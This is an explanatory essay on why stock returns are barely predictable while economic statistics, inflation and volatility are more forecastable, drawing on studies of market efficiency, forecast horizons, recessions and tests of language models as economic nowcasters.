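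In *Examining the Sources of Excess Return Predictability*, Lansing, LeRoy and Ma (2022) use a standard model in which the equity premium can be predictable only if the volatility of fundamentals such as dividends and consumption changes over time, or if investors make predictable mistakes. To look for mistakes, they measured how far Treasury bond yields strayed from a smooth curve, which happens when traders lack the money to correct odd prices. This measure helped predict the next month's premium only in periods that included the recession of 2007 to 2009. Even in those periods, attributing the predictability to mistakes depends on whether seven other variables adequately accounted for volatility.

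Economists can more easily tell whether predictable returns reflect compensation for risk or mispricing by looking at short intervals. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper for the Nobel prize that Fama shared, compensation for risk should matter less over days or weeks than over years. *Fads, Martingales, and Market Efficiency* uses the same reasoning to separate overreaction from real changes in required returns. For example, if an index predictably rose 1% every Tuesday, it would be hard to explain the pattern as compensation for risk.

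### Why some predictability has to remain

Economists tell a joke about an economist who won't pick up a $100 bill from the sidewalk because, if it were real, someone would already have taken it. But if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would look for bills, and they would stay there.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued formally in 1980 that a market cannot be perfectly efficient when information is costly. Research costs money, as Franzoni (2026) explains in lecture slides. If prices already contained everything that research could uncover, the people doing it would earn no more than those who only looked at prices. They would stop, and the information would no longer get into prices. According to Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Efficient Capital Markets*, extreme efficiency is internally inconsistent for this reason.

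In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the market settles where informed traders' extra profits just cover the cost of their information. Prices reveal only part of what those traders know, because the supply of the asset also varies randomly. An outsider who sees a high price can't tell whether good news or low supply caused it.

The profits needed to cover the cost of research can be tiny compared with the market's movements. A fund that manages $1 billion and spends $5 million a year on research needs an extra return of 0.5% a year, or about 0.04% a month, to break even. A broad index typically moves by 4% or 5% in a month. So the paradox implies that returns must be slightly predictable, but not that an outside observer could detect the predictable part, let alone profit from it after paying for the research.

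### Patterns that fade with use

Traders also destroy patterns by trading on them. If the index reliably rose in the first week of January, people would buy in the last week of December to profit from it. Their purchases would push up the December price and leave less of a rise for January. Others would then buy even earlier.

Timmermann and Granger (2004) argue in *Efficient market hypothesis and forecasting* that a stable pattern is likely to disappear once many investors discover it. A model fitted to twenty years of data may therefore describe a relation that held for only the first fifteen and that may have ended because investors discovered it. More data doesn't solve this problem as it would if the relation were fixed.

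The best-known measurement comes from McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They collected 97 characteristics, such as a company's size or recent returns, that earlier studies had found to predict which stocks would do better than others. For each characteristic, they formed a portfolio that bought the stocks with high predicted returns and sold short those with low ones. They compared its returns during the original study's sample period, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

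Compared with the original sample period, returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A portfolio that earned 1% a month in the original sample would thus have earned 0.74% before publication and 0.42% afterward. Few investors would have known of the result before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop as an upper limit on the effect of luck and data mining, in which researchers try many variables and report the ones that happen to work. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. Returns fell less for patterns in stocks that were costly or risky to trade, which supports that explanation.

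Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 return patterns in 39 countries and found that they reliably weakened after publication only in the United States. Publication alone therefore does not remove a pattern. Perhaps fewer traders were looking for these patterns in other countries, or trading on them cost more there.

In a more recent case, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked ChatGPT whether news headlines were good or bad for the companies concerned. They used only headlines published after the model's training data ended, so that it could not have already seen what happened next. The answers predicted next-day stock returns, especially for small companies and after bad news. In a later version of the paper, they reported that the returns from trading on these answers had fallen as more people adopted language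 models. Timmermann and Granger would have predicted this, although a decline over a few years could have other causes.

Both examples concern differences between stocks, which are easier to exploit than movements in the whole index. A trader can buy one group of stocks and sell another to avoid most of the risk that the market will fall. Someone who bets that the index will rise has to bear that risk. Competition may therefore remove patterns in the index more slowly, and the joint-hypothesis problem is harder to avoid for the index.

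### Why economic forecasts survive being used

No such competition affects the unemployment rate. If economists correctly predict that it will rise from 4.0% to 4.1% next month, nobody can push it up to 4.1% today by trading on the forecast. Employers hire and fire for their own reasons, and most of them never see the forecast.

Forecasts can also change the economy, though more slowly than they change stock prices. A central bank that forecasts high inflation may raise interest rates and so bring inflation below its forecast. Households that hear predictions of a recession may spend less and help to cause one. But interest rates usually take many months to have much effect on inflation, so the central bank's response is a greater problem for forecasts a year or two ahead than for forecasts of next month's figures.

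A good forecast of an economic statistic does not help predict the return on a bet on that statistic if the price of the bet already reflects the forecast. On the prediction market Polymarket, for example, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an official statistic falls within a certain range. Suppose economists know there is an 80% chance that the unemployment rate will be 4.1%. If the contract for 4.1% already costs 80 cents, a buyer gains 20 cents four times out of five and loses 80 cents the other time, for an average profit of zero.

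### Unpredictable returns do not prove that prices are right

Share prices can be wrong even when nobody can forecast returns, as LeRoy's derivation shows. Suppose future dividends justify an index level of 4,000, but the index stands at 5,000. If investors expect the extra 1,000 points to grow at the required return, they will earn the required return on average, just as they would in a correctly priced market. Returns are therefore still unpredictable, even though the index is 25% too high.

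A pricing error that slowly corrects itself is almost as hard to detect. Suppose the index is 30% too high and the gap shrinks by 2% of its size each month. At first this lowers the expected return by about 0.6 percentage points a month. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, it would take about 19 years of data to distinguish a reduction of that size from chance, but half the gap would disappear in less than three years. Cochrane and Moskowitz, who think markets are broadly efficient, accept that a small but persistent anomaly in returns can add up to a large error in the price.

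Direct evidence of wrong prices exists in a few cases where the joint-hypothesis problem does not arise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites research on Royal Dutch Shell, whose stock traded at different prices in the United States and the Netherlands even though the payoffs were identical. The evidence for whole indices is more disputed. For example, Shiller claims in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* that prices vary more than later dividends can explain.

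A wrong price helps forecasters, though, only if they can see the error and tell when it will shrink. On October 19, 1987, US stocks lost about 22% of their value. LeRoy considers this strong evidence against efficiency, because no economic news that day came close to justifying the crash and it did the economy almost no harm. Cochrane and Moskowitz reply that a crash counts against informational efficiency only if people could have predicted it. LeRoy may well be right that prices were wrong either before or after the crash, but in that case even a perfect forecast of the economy in 1988 would not have warned anyone about it.

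## Why can output, prices and employment be forecast, and how far ahead?

A share price can adjust to news within seconds, but average wages, rents and employment take months or years to adjust because people sign contracts, train staff and start construction projects that they can't cheaply abandon. Forecasters who know about these commitments can make useful forecasts for the next few months. For GDP growth, most of the advantage from this knowledge disappears after about two quarters. Some of the apparent persistence in economic statistics also comes from the way agencies calculate them.

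### Contracts, hiring and other sources of inertia

Many employers and landlords fix wages and rents for a year at a time, on different dates. If a quarter of all pay agreements are renewed each quarter, and the typical raise suddenly goes from 2% to 6%, average wage growth will be 3% after one quarter, 4% after two, 5% after three and 6% after a year. Anyone who sees the first batch of agreements can predict much of the rise. Rents affect the US consumer price index in a similar way, because the index covers existing tenants as well as people who have just moved.

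Employment changes slowly because finding and training workers takes time and money. In an economy where 2% of employed people lose their jobs each month and 30% of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at 6.25%. If a recession pushes it to 10%, over the next month 1.8% of the labor force will lose jobs and 3% will find them, which leaves unemployment at 8.8%. The gap from 6.25% shrinks by about a third each month, so the rate follows an AR(1) with a φ of 0.68. Actual unemployment is more persistent than this because employers tend to hire slowly for a long time after a recession.

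It is less obvious that household spending can be forecast. The economist Robert Hall used reasoning much like Samuelson's to argue in 1978 that consumption should be close to a random walk. People who plan ahead cut their spending as soon as they expect to earn less, so only news should change their spending. In practice, habits slow the adjustment, and people who can't borrow have to wait for expected income to arrive before they can spend it.

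Companies usually finish a building once they have started it, so Diebold and Kilian could still predict part of the spending on structures five years ahead. Spending on equipment was much less predictable. Overall, Diebold and Kilian describe private investment as one of the least predictable components of spending.

Governments and central banks also make the economy easier to forecast, because central banks often move interest rates in a series of small steps and governments usually announce tax changes well in advance. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) studied the average forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collected from professional forecasters for the G7 countries and the euro area between 1996 and 2016. Inflation forecasts for Japan were informative only three or four quarters ahead when the periods around large sales tax changes were excluded, but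 at least six quarters ahead, the longest horizon in the data, when those periods were included. Many shoppers buy goods such as refrigerators before a sales tax rise, but their early purchases don't change when the tax rises.

### Persistence that comes from averaging

GDP measures output over a whole quarter, and a quarterly unemployment rate is the average of three monthly rates. Averages like these can be partly predictable even when the underlying series is a random walk.

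The simplest case has two months in each period. Call the monthly shocks ε₁, ε₂ and so on. The change from the average of months 1 and 2 to the average of months 3 and 4 is

½ε₂ + ε₃ + ½ε₄

and the next change is

½ε₄ + ε₅ + ½ε₆

Both changes contain half of ε₄, because a shock in month 4 raises only half of the second period but all of the third, so part of its effect shows up late. The covariance of the two changes is ¼ and the variance of each is 1½, so their correlation is 1/6.

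Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages in a Random Chain*, worked out the general result. For averages of m values, as Franses (2019), in *IMA(1,1) as a new benchmark for forecast evaluation*, states it, the correlation between successive changes is

(m² − 1) / (2(2m² + 1))

This gives 0.21 for quarterly averages of monthly values and approaches 0.25 as m grows. Correlations between changes further apart are zero. Franses therefore suggests replacing the random walk benchmark with a model that adds a fraction of the last forecast error to the current value. A correlation of 0.25 lets an AR(1) model explain about 6% of the variation in the next change, so averaging can account for only a small part of the predictability of a series like payroll employment. But explaining 6% of the variation in monthly stock returns would be remarkable.

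Averaging a stock index has the same effect. If an index stands at 5,000 for the first half of March and 5,200 for the second half, its March average is 5,100. At the end of March, the best forecast for the April average is about 5,200, a rise of 2%. Nobody can earn that 2%, because the index is already at 5,200.

The effect is larger in annual GDP figures. If output grows by 1% in each quarter of one year and then stays flat throughout the next, the second year's output is about 1.5% above the first year's. A forecaster who predicts in January that output will grow by 1.5% that year may only be calculating the carry-over from the previous year's growth.

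Year-on-year rates are also predictable because successive readings overlap. Two successive monthly readings of twelve-month inflation share eleven of their twelve monthly price changes. Even if monthly changes were white noise, someone who knew the past ones could explain 92% of the variation in the twelve-month rate one month ahead, 50% six months ahead and none a year ahead.

Seasonal adjustment can make a series harder or easier to forecast. When statisticians remove regular patterns, such as extra hiring before Christmas, they take out the movements that are easiest to forecast. But they estimate those patterns with moving averages, which can spread the effect of one unusual month to neighboring months and to the same month in other years. Because adjusted figures for past months also draw on data from later months, a researcher who tests a model on today's version of them gives the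 model a little information from the future.

### Nowcasting

Many economic forecasts concern a period that is already over. The US government publishes its first estimate of third-quarter GDP near the end of October, but by then it has published three months of employment figures and plenty of data on sales and production. A nowcast uses such partial data to estimate the unpublished figure.

This is much easier than forecasting a future quarter because of the arithmetic of averages. The table shows forecasts of the change in the quarterly average, assuming that monthly employment follows a random walk and is not revised.

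| Latest month known | Share of the variation already determined |
|---|---|
| Last month of the previous quarter | 26% |
| First month of the quarter | 74% |
| Second month | 95% |
| Third month | 100% |

Employment in the first month matters most because it carries over into the next two months. Real nowcasts are less accurate than this, because early data have errors and output doesn't move exactly in line with employment. Still, a forecaster can appear to predict the economy well by collecting figures quickly, without knowing anything about the future.

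### Language models as nowcasters

LiveMacroEval, the test by Zhao and colleagues that provided the previous section's results on stock prices, mainly tests nowcasting. The four language models updated their estimates of the sixteen indicators every hour, from the last week of the month or quarter being measured until the official release. The releases ran from December 2025 to early May 2026. The figures were not yet published, so the models could not have memorized them or found them online. The researchers also looked for signs that the models had copied the professional forecasts and found none.

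GPT-5's tie with the Bloomberg consensus was a score of +0.004, where zero is the consensus's own score. Zhao and colleagues calculate the score from the squared errors of the stock price moves that the estimates imply:

(consensus errors − model errors) / (consensus errors + model errors)

A score of +0.004 means GPT-5's squared errors were 0.8% smaller. The other three models scored below the consensus, and the weakest, Qwen3-80B, did no better than an automatic time-series model.

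This score gives most weight to indicators that usually move stock prices, such as consumer prices and payrolls, so it is not an average error for the sixteen indicators. Even someone who knew every figure in advance would score well below the maximum of 1, because stocks also move for other reasons.

The models did worst on inflation and consumer spending. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index for personal consumption accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall against the consensus. Models did better than the consensus on output and housing, perhaps because they could keep adding new data after the economists had submitted their forecasts. All of them scored close to zero on the labor market.

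Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly bets on the prediction market Polymarket, using estimates for February and March 2026. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast and the Bloomberg consensus earned more than any of the language models. On GDP, three of the four models beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the New York Fed's nowcast beat them all. These rankings are weak evidence. For example, all 1,423 bets that GPT-5 made on GDP in the March window depended on a single published number.

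In July and August 2026, the researchers ran a second test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model alone scored −0.080, which means its squared errors were about 17% larger than the consensus's. A team of agents built on the same model, with a researcher and an independent checker, scored +0.020. The single model departed too far from the consensus. Its predicted surprises averaged 0.97 on a standardized scale, while the actual ones averaged 0.62, and it got the sign right only 38% of the time. The team's predicted surprises averaged 0.26 and had the right sign 54% of the time. The team did better partly because it predicted smaller surprises. Economists in the Livingston Survey could similarly have improved their stock forecasts by varying them less.

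All of these models date from 2025, and more capable ones have come out since. But a better model can't do much about sampling error in the household survey, which Zhao and colleagues suggest may limit how accurately anyone can forecast unemployment.

### How far ahead forecasts remain useful

Beyond some horizon, a forecast is no more accurate than the long-run average of the series. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, call this limit the content horizon. They measured it with out-of-sample R² relative to the average, using data from 1969 to 2004. They tested autoregressions, models that condensed up to about 200 US series into a few factors, and combinations of the two. The table shows the longest horizon at which their best method had an R² of at least 5%.

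| US series | Content horizon |
|---|---|
| Real disposable income, monthly growth | None |
| Industrial production, monthly growth | 1 month |
| Real GDP, quarterly growth | 1 quarter |
| Three-month interest rate minus inflation | 28 months |
| Consumer prices, monthly inflation | 36 months or more |
| Consumer prices, twelve-month inflation | 36 months or more |

Beyond the shortest horizons, output growth was therefore almost as hard to forecast as stock returns. The large factor models didn't extend the forecast range much, so a lack of data was probably not the main problem.

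Professional forecasters did slightly better on GDP. Breitung and Knüppel compared the squared forecast errors with the variance of the outcomes, then tested whether forecasts and outcomes were correlated. Across the eight economies, forecasts of quarterly GDP growth were informative for a median of 1.5 quarters beyond the current one by the first test and 2 by the second. For household consumption, the medians were 0.5 and 3 quarters. By the first test, even estimates of current-quarter consumption were uninformative in Britain and Japan, which is consistent with Hall's theory of consumption.

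These limits are probably too short. In one set of simulations by Breitung and Knüppel, the series was slightly forecastable four quarters ahead, but their tests detected this in only 1% to 3% of cases. The forecasts may have contained some information about GDP a year ahead, but too little for the tests to detect in 79 quarters of data.

The limit also depends on how GDP growth is measured. Breitung and Knüppel cite earlier work that found forecasts were useful up to about one quarter ahead for quarterly growth, four quarters for year-on-year growth and six quarters for annual growth. Much of that difference comes from the overlap and averaging in the year-on-year and annual measures.

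For inflation, Galbraith and Tkacz found useful forecasts three years ahead, while Breitung and Knüppel found a median limit of three quarters. A likely reason for the difference is that average inflation was much higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. If, for example, inflation averages 6% in the first half of a sample and 2% in the second, and varies unpredictably around each average with a standard deviation of one point, the overall variance is 5, of which 4 comes from the difference between the halves. A forecaster who knows only which half it is will have an R² of 80% at almost any horizon, but cannot tell whether inflation will rise or fall next year. Galbraith and Tkacz warn that a change of this kind may have exaggerated their inflation horizons.

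Even the three-quarter limit may overstate how far ahead professional forecasters can predict inflation. The forecasts in Breitung and Knüppel are for year-on-year rates, and the rate three quarters ahead includes price changes in the current quarter, for which forecasters already have some data. This overlap alone could produce the three-quarter limit. At longer horizons, the forecasters mostly predicted the average. In 2016, their long-range US forecasts settled at about 2.3%, close to the average inflation rate of 2.27% over the whole period.

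Unemployment is easier to forecast because its level is persistent, but errors still grow quickly with the length of the forecast when the economy changes direction. The US rate rose from 5.0% in December 2007 to 7.3% in December 2008. Over that year, someone who predicted each month that the rate would stay the same the next month would have missed by a little over 0.2 percentage points on average. Someone who predicted in December 2007 that it would be the same a year later would have missed by 2.3 points.

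Economists routinely publish forecasts beyond these limits. Galbraith and Tkacz looked at about eighty forecasting studies and found that the median study of US GDP forecast up to eight quarters ahead. Weather forecasters, by comparison, rarely give the public daily temperature forecasts beyond about a week. A company planning a factory still needs a growth figure for five years ahead, but the best available number may be the historical average.

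### Missed recessions

Economists rarely predict recessions a year in advance. In *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?* (2001), Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund compared private forecasts with outcomes in many countries and called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". By his count, forecasters predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year ahead.

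*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) extended this work to 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Forecasters usually realized that a recession year would be worse than normal, but they underestimated how much worse until the year was almost over. Official and private forecasts were nearly identical, so both missed the same recessions.

Some of this failure is unavoidable. Suppose annual growth is normally distributed with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 2 points, so output falls in about one year in nine. If the best possible forecast a year ahead has an R² of 10%, the forecasts will have a standard deviation of only 0.63 points. A forecast below zero would then be a four-standard-deviation event, so even an ideal forecaster would almost never predict a fall in output. With an R² of 60%, which might be realistic once the year is well under way,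 forecasts would be negative about half as often as output fell.

A forecaster in this position can still give a useful warning as a probability. With an R² of 10%, the chance of a fall in output rises from about 9% to about 21% when the central forecast for output growth drops from 2.5% to 1.5%. Counting how many recessions economists "predicted" leaves out such warnings.

But An, Jalles and Loungani also found that forecasters revised their forecasts too slowly as bad news came in and missed strong booms. Low predictability doesn't explain the slow revisions, because an efficient forecaster would use new information immediately. The researchers suggest that forecasters may be reluctant to accept news, good or bad, that would change their view of the economy.

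### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

In December 2020, the median forecast of Federal Reserve officials was that consumer prices would rise 1.8% during 2021, on the measure the Fed targets. Prices rose more than 5%. In December 2021, their median forecast was that inflation would fall to 2.6% in 2022, but it was again above 5%.

The first error is easier to excuse because few people in 2020 could have known how strongly spending would recover or how long factories and ports would struggle to keep up. By the end of 2021, inflation was already high, and much of the increase had yet to reach prices set by yearly contracts and leases. The officials could not have known in December that Russia would invade Ukraine and that energy and food prices would rise as a result, but a no-change forecast would still have been much closer for 2022.

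No-change forecasts are not more accurate in general, however. In December 2022, the officials forecast 3.1% inflation for 2023, and the outcome was slightly below 3%. A no-change forecast would have missed by more than two points. The main difficulty was judging how long the shock would last. Inflation's average persistence over earlier decades was a poor guide because those decades included only a few comparable surges, mostly in the 1970s.

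Newer models may handle such episodes better. Carriero and colleagues mention BISTRO, a neural network from the Bank for International Settlements that correctly forecast how persistent the 2021 surge would be. But they note that none of the earlier models of this type fully avoided using later information, either outcomes or revised data. A successful test run after the event is weaker evidence than a forecast published in 2021 would have been.

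### How inflation targeting hides predictable movements

Many central banks try to keep inflation near 2%. When they expect it to rise above the target, they raise interest rates to hold it down. If they do this well, inflation moves away from the target only in ways they could not foresee.

A small model makes this precise. Let inflation a year from now be

2% + x + a + ε

where x is a disturbance that the central bank can already see, a is the effect of its response, and ε is a surprise. Suppose x has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and ε of 1 point, and that the two are unrelated.

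| Share of x that the bank offsets | Variance of inflation | Squared error of the best forecast | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 1 | 69% |
| Half | 1.56 | 1 | 36% |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The best forecast is equally accurate in every row. The R² falls because always predicting 2% becomes a much better benchmark. James Stock and Mark Watson described this pattern in US data in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007). Forecast errors had become smaller since the mid-1980s, but economists found it harder to improve on a simple model based on past inflation alone.

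A central bank acts on its inflation forecasts until there is little left to predict, much as traders do with stock prices. But interest rates take time to affect inflation, so inflation can remain forecastable for a few months even under a very successful central bank.

Inflation can be hard to predict even if economists understand what causes it. A central bank that offsets every foreseeable disturbance moves the predictable part out of inflation and into interest rates. A perfect thermostat has a similar effect in a house. The indoor temperature is unrelated to the weather and to how much fuel the furnace burns, although both affect it, so someone who saw only the indoor temperature might conclude that heating doesn't work. The fuel bill would be easier to predict because it rises every winter.

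## How much of an index return can be forecast, and why is volatility easier?

Trading leaves stock returns even less predictable than a good central bank leaves inflation. The best statistical models explain perhaps 1% or 2% of the variation in monthly index returns. Volatility, or how far the index is likely to move in either direction, is much easier to forecast. A few weeks of prices are enough to measure an index's volatility fairly well, while a century of prices gives only a rough idea of its average return.

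Suppose the equity premium averages 6% a year and annual returns have a volatility, or standard deviation, of 16 percentage points, both close to the long US record. The premium grows in proportion to time, while volatility grows with the square root of time if returns in different months are uncorrelated. The monthly premium is then 0.5% and monthly volatility is 16/√12, or 4.6 points, about nine times as large.

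### A century of returns is a small sample

The standard error of an average measures how far it typically lies from the true mean. In this example, it is 16/√T percentage points with T years of data. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant only if it is at least two standard errors from zero, a threshold that a 6% premium reaches after about 28 years. Estimating the premium to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 983 years.

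Merton (1980) showed in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* that the accuracy of an estimated mean return depends only on the length of the period the data cover, and that sampling more often within that period doesn't improve it. Log returns add up over time, so the sum of ten years of daily log returns is the log of the last price minus the log of the first, and every price in between cancels out. Daily, monthly and annual data therefore all give the same average annual return.

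Merton studied 52 years of US returns, from 1926 to 1978. Stocks beat Treasury bills by an average of 0.655% a month, with a standard deviation of 5.88 percentage points. The standard error was 0.24 points a month, so the true premium could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 13% a year. Merton tried three models of how the premium might vary with risk. Their average estimates ranged from 8.3% to 12.0% a year, and he doubted that the return data could reject any of the models.

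The historical average is a hard benchmark to beat. With 28 years of data, it typically misses the true monthly premium by a quarter of a percentage point, which is a large error for someone planning for retirement. But next month's return will typically differ from even the true premium by 4.6 points. The error in the average therefore adds only about 0.3% to the squared error of the forecast. Since estimating the average better would improve the forecast so little, a rival model has to predict how the expected return changes from month to month.

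### How long it takes to find a weak signal

Suppose such a predictor exists and has a true monthly R² of 0.5%. The signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the forecastable part of the return divided by the variance of the rest, is then 1 to 199. The best forecast has a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points around the average return of 0.5%, so in most months it lies between about 0.2% and 0.8%, while actual returns mostly lie between −4% and 5%.

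A researcher who regresses N monthly returns on this predictor can expect a t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, of roughly

√(N × R² / (1 − R²))

For this to reach 2, N must be 796 months, or about 66 years. Even then, about half of all samples of that length would give a lower value by chance. An 80% chance of detecting the predictor would require about 130 years of data.

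With an R² of 25%, the same calculation gives 12 observations. An AR(1) with a φ of 0.5, which is not especially persistent for an economic series, has this R² one month ahead. An economist might therefore detect a pattern that strong in a year of monthly data, while a finance researcher could study the stock market predictor for a whole career without being sure it was real.

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) reports that, if returns are normally distributed, an R² of 1% is equivalent to about 0.005 nats of information per forecast, or 0.007 bits. About 138 of these forecasts would add up to one bit, which is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. By comparison, the last value of an AR(1) process with a φ of 0.9 provides 1.2 bits about the next value.

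Even a real predictor may not produce useful forecasts, because the forecaster must also estimate how strongly returns respond to it. Estimating one extra coefficient from N months of data adds about 1/N of the return variance to the squared error. With 20 years of data, that is 0.42%, which offsets most of the 0.5% that the predictor can explain. With less than about 17 years, the forecaster would do better to use the historical average. Estimating ten coefficients from 20 years of data would add about 4%.

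Torous and Valkanov (2000), in *Boundaries of Predictability*, reached the same conclusion for persistent predictors such as the dividend yield. They simulated returns that depended on a predictor, in samples of 75, 200 and 850 observations, roughly what researchers have in annual, quarterly and monthly data. As the signal weakened, the estimated effects were further from the true effect, and the usual test almost never detected the relation. They also proved that when the signal-to-noise ratio is close to zero, the correct model forecasts no better than the average past return.

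### How much predictability could survive competition?

Even a small R² can be worth a lot of money. The standard measure of reward for risk is the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average excess return (its return above that on bills) divided by its volatility. For the market in this example, the ratio is 0.5/4.6, or 0.108 a month and 0.375 a year. *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) reports almost exactly the same figures for US data going back to 1871.

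Their model connects this ratio to R². Next month's excess return is μ + x + ε, where μ is the average, x is a zero-mean signal that the investor can see in advance, and ε is unpredictable.

1. Once the investor has seen x, the expected excess return is μ + x and the remaining risk is σ(ε). The Sharpe ratio for that month is (μ + x)/σ(ε).
2. The average of its square over many months is (μ² + σ²(x))/σ²(ε).
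3. Dividing the top and bottom by the total variance of returns gives (S² + R²)/(1 − R²), where S is the market's own Sharpe ratio.

Without a signal, this equals S², and its square root is the typical Sharpe ratio of an investor who uses the forecast. The table also shows the average excess return of a mean-variance investor, who weighs expected return against variance, as a multiple of what the same investor would earn without the forecast.

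| Monthly R² | Data needed for an expected t-statistic of 2 | Annualized Sharpe ratio | Average excess return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None would suffice | 0.38 | 1.0 times |
| 0.5% | 66 years | 0.45 | 1.4 times |
| 1% | 33 years | 0.51 | 1.9 times |
| 3.4% | 9.5 years | 0.75 | 4.0 times |
| 5% | 6.3 years | 0.88 | 5.5 times |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.78 | 23 times |

An investor using forecasts with a monthly R² of about 3.4% could achieve double the market's Sharpe ratio. Researchers could detect a predictor that strong with about ten years of data, and competition among traders would then remove most of the pattern. Campbell and Thompson conclude that investors should suspect that a regression with a large R² is spurious, because its forecasts would be implausibly profitable.

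The threshold rises with the forecast horizon. The squared Sharpe ratio, S², is 14% for annual returns, compared with 1.2% for monthly returns, and doubling the annual Sharpe ratio would take an R² of 27%. An R² of 8% would therefore be astonishing for monthly returns but not for annual ones.

### The bounds of Ross and Zhou

Economists have also derived formal limits on R². The best known is Stephen Ross's, which Huang and Zhou (2017), in *Upper Bounds on Return Predictability*, state as

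R² ≤ γ²σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the market's return and γ is the risk aversion of the most risk-averse investor. The bound applies if predictable returns are a reward for risk. In that case, the variation in the value of an extra dollar between good and bad times limits how much expected returns can vary. For someone who holds the whole market, that value has a standard deviation of about γσ.

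The result depends heavily on γ. Huang and Zhou follow earlier work in setting γ to 10, which gives a limit of about 20% when monthly volatility is 4.5%. They also mention that Ross thought a γ of 5 was large enough, which would cut the limit to 5%. Two studies of actual investors found average values close to 3, but the formula uses the maximum, not the average.

A limit of 20% excludes almost nothing. As the table shows, it would allow a strategy with nearly five times the market's Sharpe ratio. Huang and Zhou note that no known predictor consistently reaches even 5% in monthly data.

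Zhou (2010), in *How much stock return predictability can we expect*, tightened the bound by asking what a particular theory says investors worry about:

R² ≤ ρ²γ²σ²

In this version, ρ is the correlation between the theory's risk variables, such as consumption growth, and the valuation of an extra dollar. Of the valuations consistent with observed asset returns, this version uses the least volatile one. Since ρ² can't exceed 1, Zhou's limit is never higher than Ross's. If the theory's variables account for a tenth of the variation in that valuation, ρ² is 0.1 and a limit of 20% falls to 2%. Zhou's limit was low enough to matter in practice, but Ross's was not.

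Huang and Zhou later replaced ρ² with a term that also takes the predictor into account and is often below 10%. They tested three leading theories, in which expected returns vary because of people's spending habits, long-run growth risks or rare disasters. The R² values they measured were significantly above the limits for all three theories. They concluded that economists should look for new risk variables that move more closely with stock returns. But R² could also exceed these limits because investors make predictable mistakes or because researchers report only the predictors that happened to work.

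### What an R² of 0.5% is worth

Campbell and Thompson's formula also shows why a tiny R² can be valuable. The proportional increase in a mean-variance investor's average excess return is

(R² / (1 − R²)) × ((1 + S²) / S²)

An R² of 0.5% is 43% of the market's squared Sharpe ratio (S²), which is 1.17%. This comparison is more useful than one against 100%, where R² looks negligible.

An investor with a risk aversion of 3 and no forecast would keep 78% of the portfolio in stocks and earn an average of 4.7% a year above the bill rate. With the forecast, the investor would hold about 27% in stocks when the signal was one standard deviation below average, and would borrow to hold 130% when it was one standard deviation above. The average excess return would rise to 6.7%.

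About half of those two extra points compensates the investor for taking more risk. Trading costs and limits on borrowing would reduce the gain further. When Campbell and Thompson banned short selling and capped the stock holding at 150% of the portfolio, an investor would often have paid about 0.5% of the portfolio each year for the forecasts they tested. That is still a large sum for a pension fund. The investor must also know the signal's true strength, and just detecting the signal could take 66 years of data.

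### Is there hidden predictability?

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue in *Limits To (Machine) Learning* that monthly market returns are at least 20% predictable in principle, even though the best machine-learning models reach only 1% or 2%. They think the models fall short because they have too few observations to learn the pattern.

Their argument starts from a model that overfits badly. It turns 13 standard predictors into 20,000 random combinations, many more than the number of months in the data. The researchers can calculate from the predictors alone how much such a model will mistake noise for signal. Call this quantity L. If returns were pure noise, the model's out-of-sample R² would be about −L. A less negative score is therefore evidence of a real signal, and the true R² must be at least

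(out-of-sample R² + L) / (1 + L)

For example, if L is 200% and the model's measured R² is −170%, the true R² is at least 10%. A very poor forecast can therefore be evidence of predictability if it is less poor than it would be expected to be if returns were unpredictable.

This estimate is fragile because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. Bryzgalova (2026), in slides also titled *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, points out that a score of −180% in this example would cut the result to 6.7%. For actual market returns, one kind of random combination gave a lower limit of 19% and another gave 9%. Chen and colleagues had also scaled returns by recent volatility and trimmed 25 extreme months, so the 20% doesn't describe the returns investors actually earn. Many of the trimmed months were in recessions, when Bryzgalova thinks returns are most predictable.

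If the claim is right, though, the argument from competition is incomplete, because traders can't remove a pattern that nobody has enough data to learn. A monthly R² of 20% would give an investor who knew the pattern a Sharpe ratio of 1.78, but there may be no such investor. Anyone forecasting today can still attain an R² of only 1% or 2%.

### Why volatility is easier to measure

Estimates of variance become more accurate as the data become more frequent, even if the period stays the same. If returns are normally distributed and their volatility is constant, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is about

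√(2/n)

where n is the number of returns. A month has about 21 trading days, so a month of daily returns gives a relative error of 31%. A US trading day has 78 five-minute intervals, which makes 1,638 in a month and reduces the error to 3.5%. Merton calculated that the error with annual data would be about nineteen times as large as with daily data from the same years.

Volatility is easier to forecast because movements in opposite directions cancel out in the average return but not in the variance. If an index rises by 2% on Monday and falls by 2% on Tuesday, the two-day return is close to zero and reveals nothing about either move. The squared daily returns are both 4, which shows that the index has been volatile. Prices between the start and end of a period therefore contain a lot of information about volatility but almost none about the average return.

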